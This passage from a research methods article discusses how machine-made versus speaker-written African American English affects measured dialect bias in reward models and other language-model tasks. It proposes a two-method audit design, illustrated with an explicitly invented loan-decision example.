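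Running VALUE and PhonATe on the standard side of the human pairs would help settle this. Each pair would then have two AAE versions, one natural and one rule-made, with the same subject and the same empty prompt. If the rule-made versions still scored much lower, the programs' output would be the likely cause.

Two of the team's other findings rest on rule-made text alone. When prompts and answers were in AAE, the reward models picked the better of two answers 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. For example, when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored the refusal higher in standard English but scored "1234" higher in the AAE version. All 17 models also scored standard English answers higher than AAE ones when the prompt was in AAE. Given what happened to the first finding, these two may not hold if the text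 is changed.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) avoids the empty prompts by using 1,200 of ReDial's human-written pairs as prompts. It measures whether a reward model scores the same answer differently when only the prompt's dialect changes. This is closer to a user's experience, because most people who write to a chatbot in AAE get their answer in standard English.

### Does machine-made dialect understate or overstate the effect?

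*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* makes the common claim that synthetic AAE, including text from language models, underestimates real-world dialect effects. It cites ReDial and EnDive, but only ReDial could support the claim, because EnDive compared GPT-4o's rewrites with rule-based ones, and both sets were machine-made. The opposite concern is that programs produce exaggerated or broken dialect, which models then treat worse than anything a real speaker would write.

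Each view has some evidence, for different tasks:

| Task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | Human rewrites did more damage for four of five models | The writers also changed the instructions |
| Finding health answers | Natural questions had the larger gap for five of six retrievers | The patients asked about different things |
| Stereotypes | AAE tweets scored 0.097 and dense rule-made sentences about 0.058 on the same three models | The sentences came from edited prose, not tweets |
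| Scoring answers | Rule-made text had the larger gap for all 17 reward models | The human pairs were tweets without prompts |
| Answering questions in Indian English | Correcting the program's errors cut the loss from 5.7 to 4.1 points | The test covered one older model |

The last row is the best evidence of overstatement because speakers corrected the same questions that the program had altered. The reward-model result is larger but comes from a much less controlled comparison.

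The pattern may arise because artefacts matter most when a model scores the writing itself. A strange spelling makes an answer look worse, but a model solving a maths problem can often ignore it. Human writers rearrange sentences and instructions in ways that rules don't, which matters more when the model has to extract information. This explanation is a guess from a handful of studies, and it doesn't fit the stereotype result well, because judging a writer also depends on style. No study here compares human and machine-made dialect on the same texts for decisions about loans, jobs or complaints, so an auditor can't tell whether a machine-made result for these decisions understates or overstates the effect.

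REAL-AAE contains both the original tweets and Gemini's back-translations, so researchers could use it to test directly whether AAE from a language model gives the same results as the original AAE. They could count how often a model's label changes between the standard version and each AAE version. If the label changes more often for the originals, Gemini's AAE understates the effect of dialect on that task.

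### Running two methods and reporting both

An auditor who can't tell in advance which way a method errs should use two methods. Both should start from the same standard texts, as in ReDial, so that a difference in the results can't come from the subject matter. A rule-based program and a group of AAE speakers are a good combination because they make different kinds of mistakes. Using two language models is a poor choice because they may caricature the dialect in the same way.

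Speakers who took no part in the writing should then check a sample from each set, mixed together so that they don't know which method produced which text. If the texts come from templates, they can read every part, as Tonneau and colleagues had a speaker do. The report should include the gaps, the discarded items and the faults found in the sample. This is an invented example for an audit of loan decisions:

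| | Rule-made AAE | AAE that speakers wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Standard texts at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No usable change | 180 | 30 |
| Failed the check of numbers and negatives | 70 | 20 |
| Left in the audit | 750 | 950 |
| Changed meaning in a sample of 200 | 36 | 8 |
| Gap on all remaining texts | 5 points | 9 points |
| Gap on the 700 texts in both sets | 6 points | 8 points |

The methods seem to differ by 4 points, but by only 2 when the auditor compares them on the same texts. In a worst-case calculation, faults in 18% of the rule-made texts could have caused the whole of a 5-point gap, while faults in 4% could have caused only part of a 9-point gap.

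On the shared texts, the standard version cancels out. If *S*, *R* and *H* are the approval rates for the standard, rule-made and human-written versions, then

$$G_{\text{human}} - G_{\text{rule}} = (S - H) - (S - R) = R - H$$

so the auditor can compare the two AAE versions directly. Suppose the model rejects only the human-written version of 7% of the texts and only the rule-made version of 5%. The difference is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.6, so the audit has not shown that the methods differ. The 84 texts with conflicting decisions are the best ones to read closely, because each contains some wording that changed the outcome.

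An auditor who can afford only 200 or 300 human rewrites can still use them to check the direction of the result from rule-made pairs, but not its exact size. If the human and machine-made pairs give conflicting results, a small human set can't make a large machine-made one valid.

The wording of the conclusion should follow from the text:

| Text in the audit | A claim it can support |
|---|---|
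| Rule-made AAE | The model rejected more applications when they contained these AAE features |
| Rewrites by AAE speakers | The model rejected more applications after AAE speakers had rewritten them |
| AAE speakers' own applications and matched standard versions | The model rejected AAE speakers' applications more often than standard versions with the same content |
| Unrelated applications in each variety | The model rejected AAE writers more often, partly perhaps because of what they wrote |

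Even a very large rule-made set supports only the claim in the first row, not a claim about how the model treats AAE speakers.

The same rule applies to published results. In the reward-model study, 17 reward models gave chatbot answers lower scores after two programs had added AAE grammar and spelling, but the results for pairs written by people were mixed. The average effects, 0.68 for the machine-generated pairs and −0.07 for the human-written pairs, should be reported separately. Averaging them would give about 0.3, which would suggest a moderate bias against AAE that neither set of texts produced.
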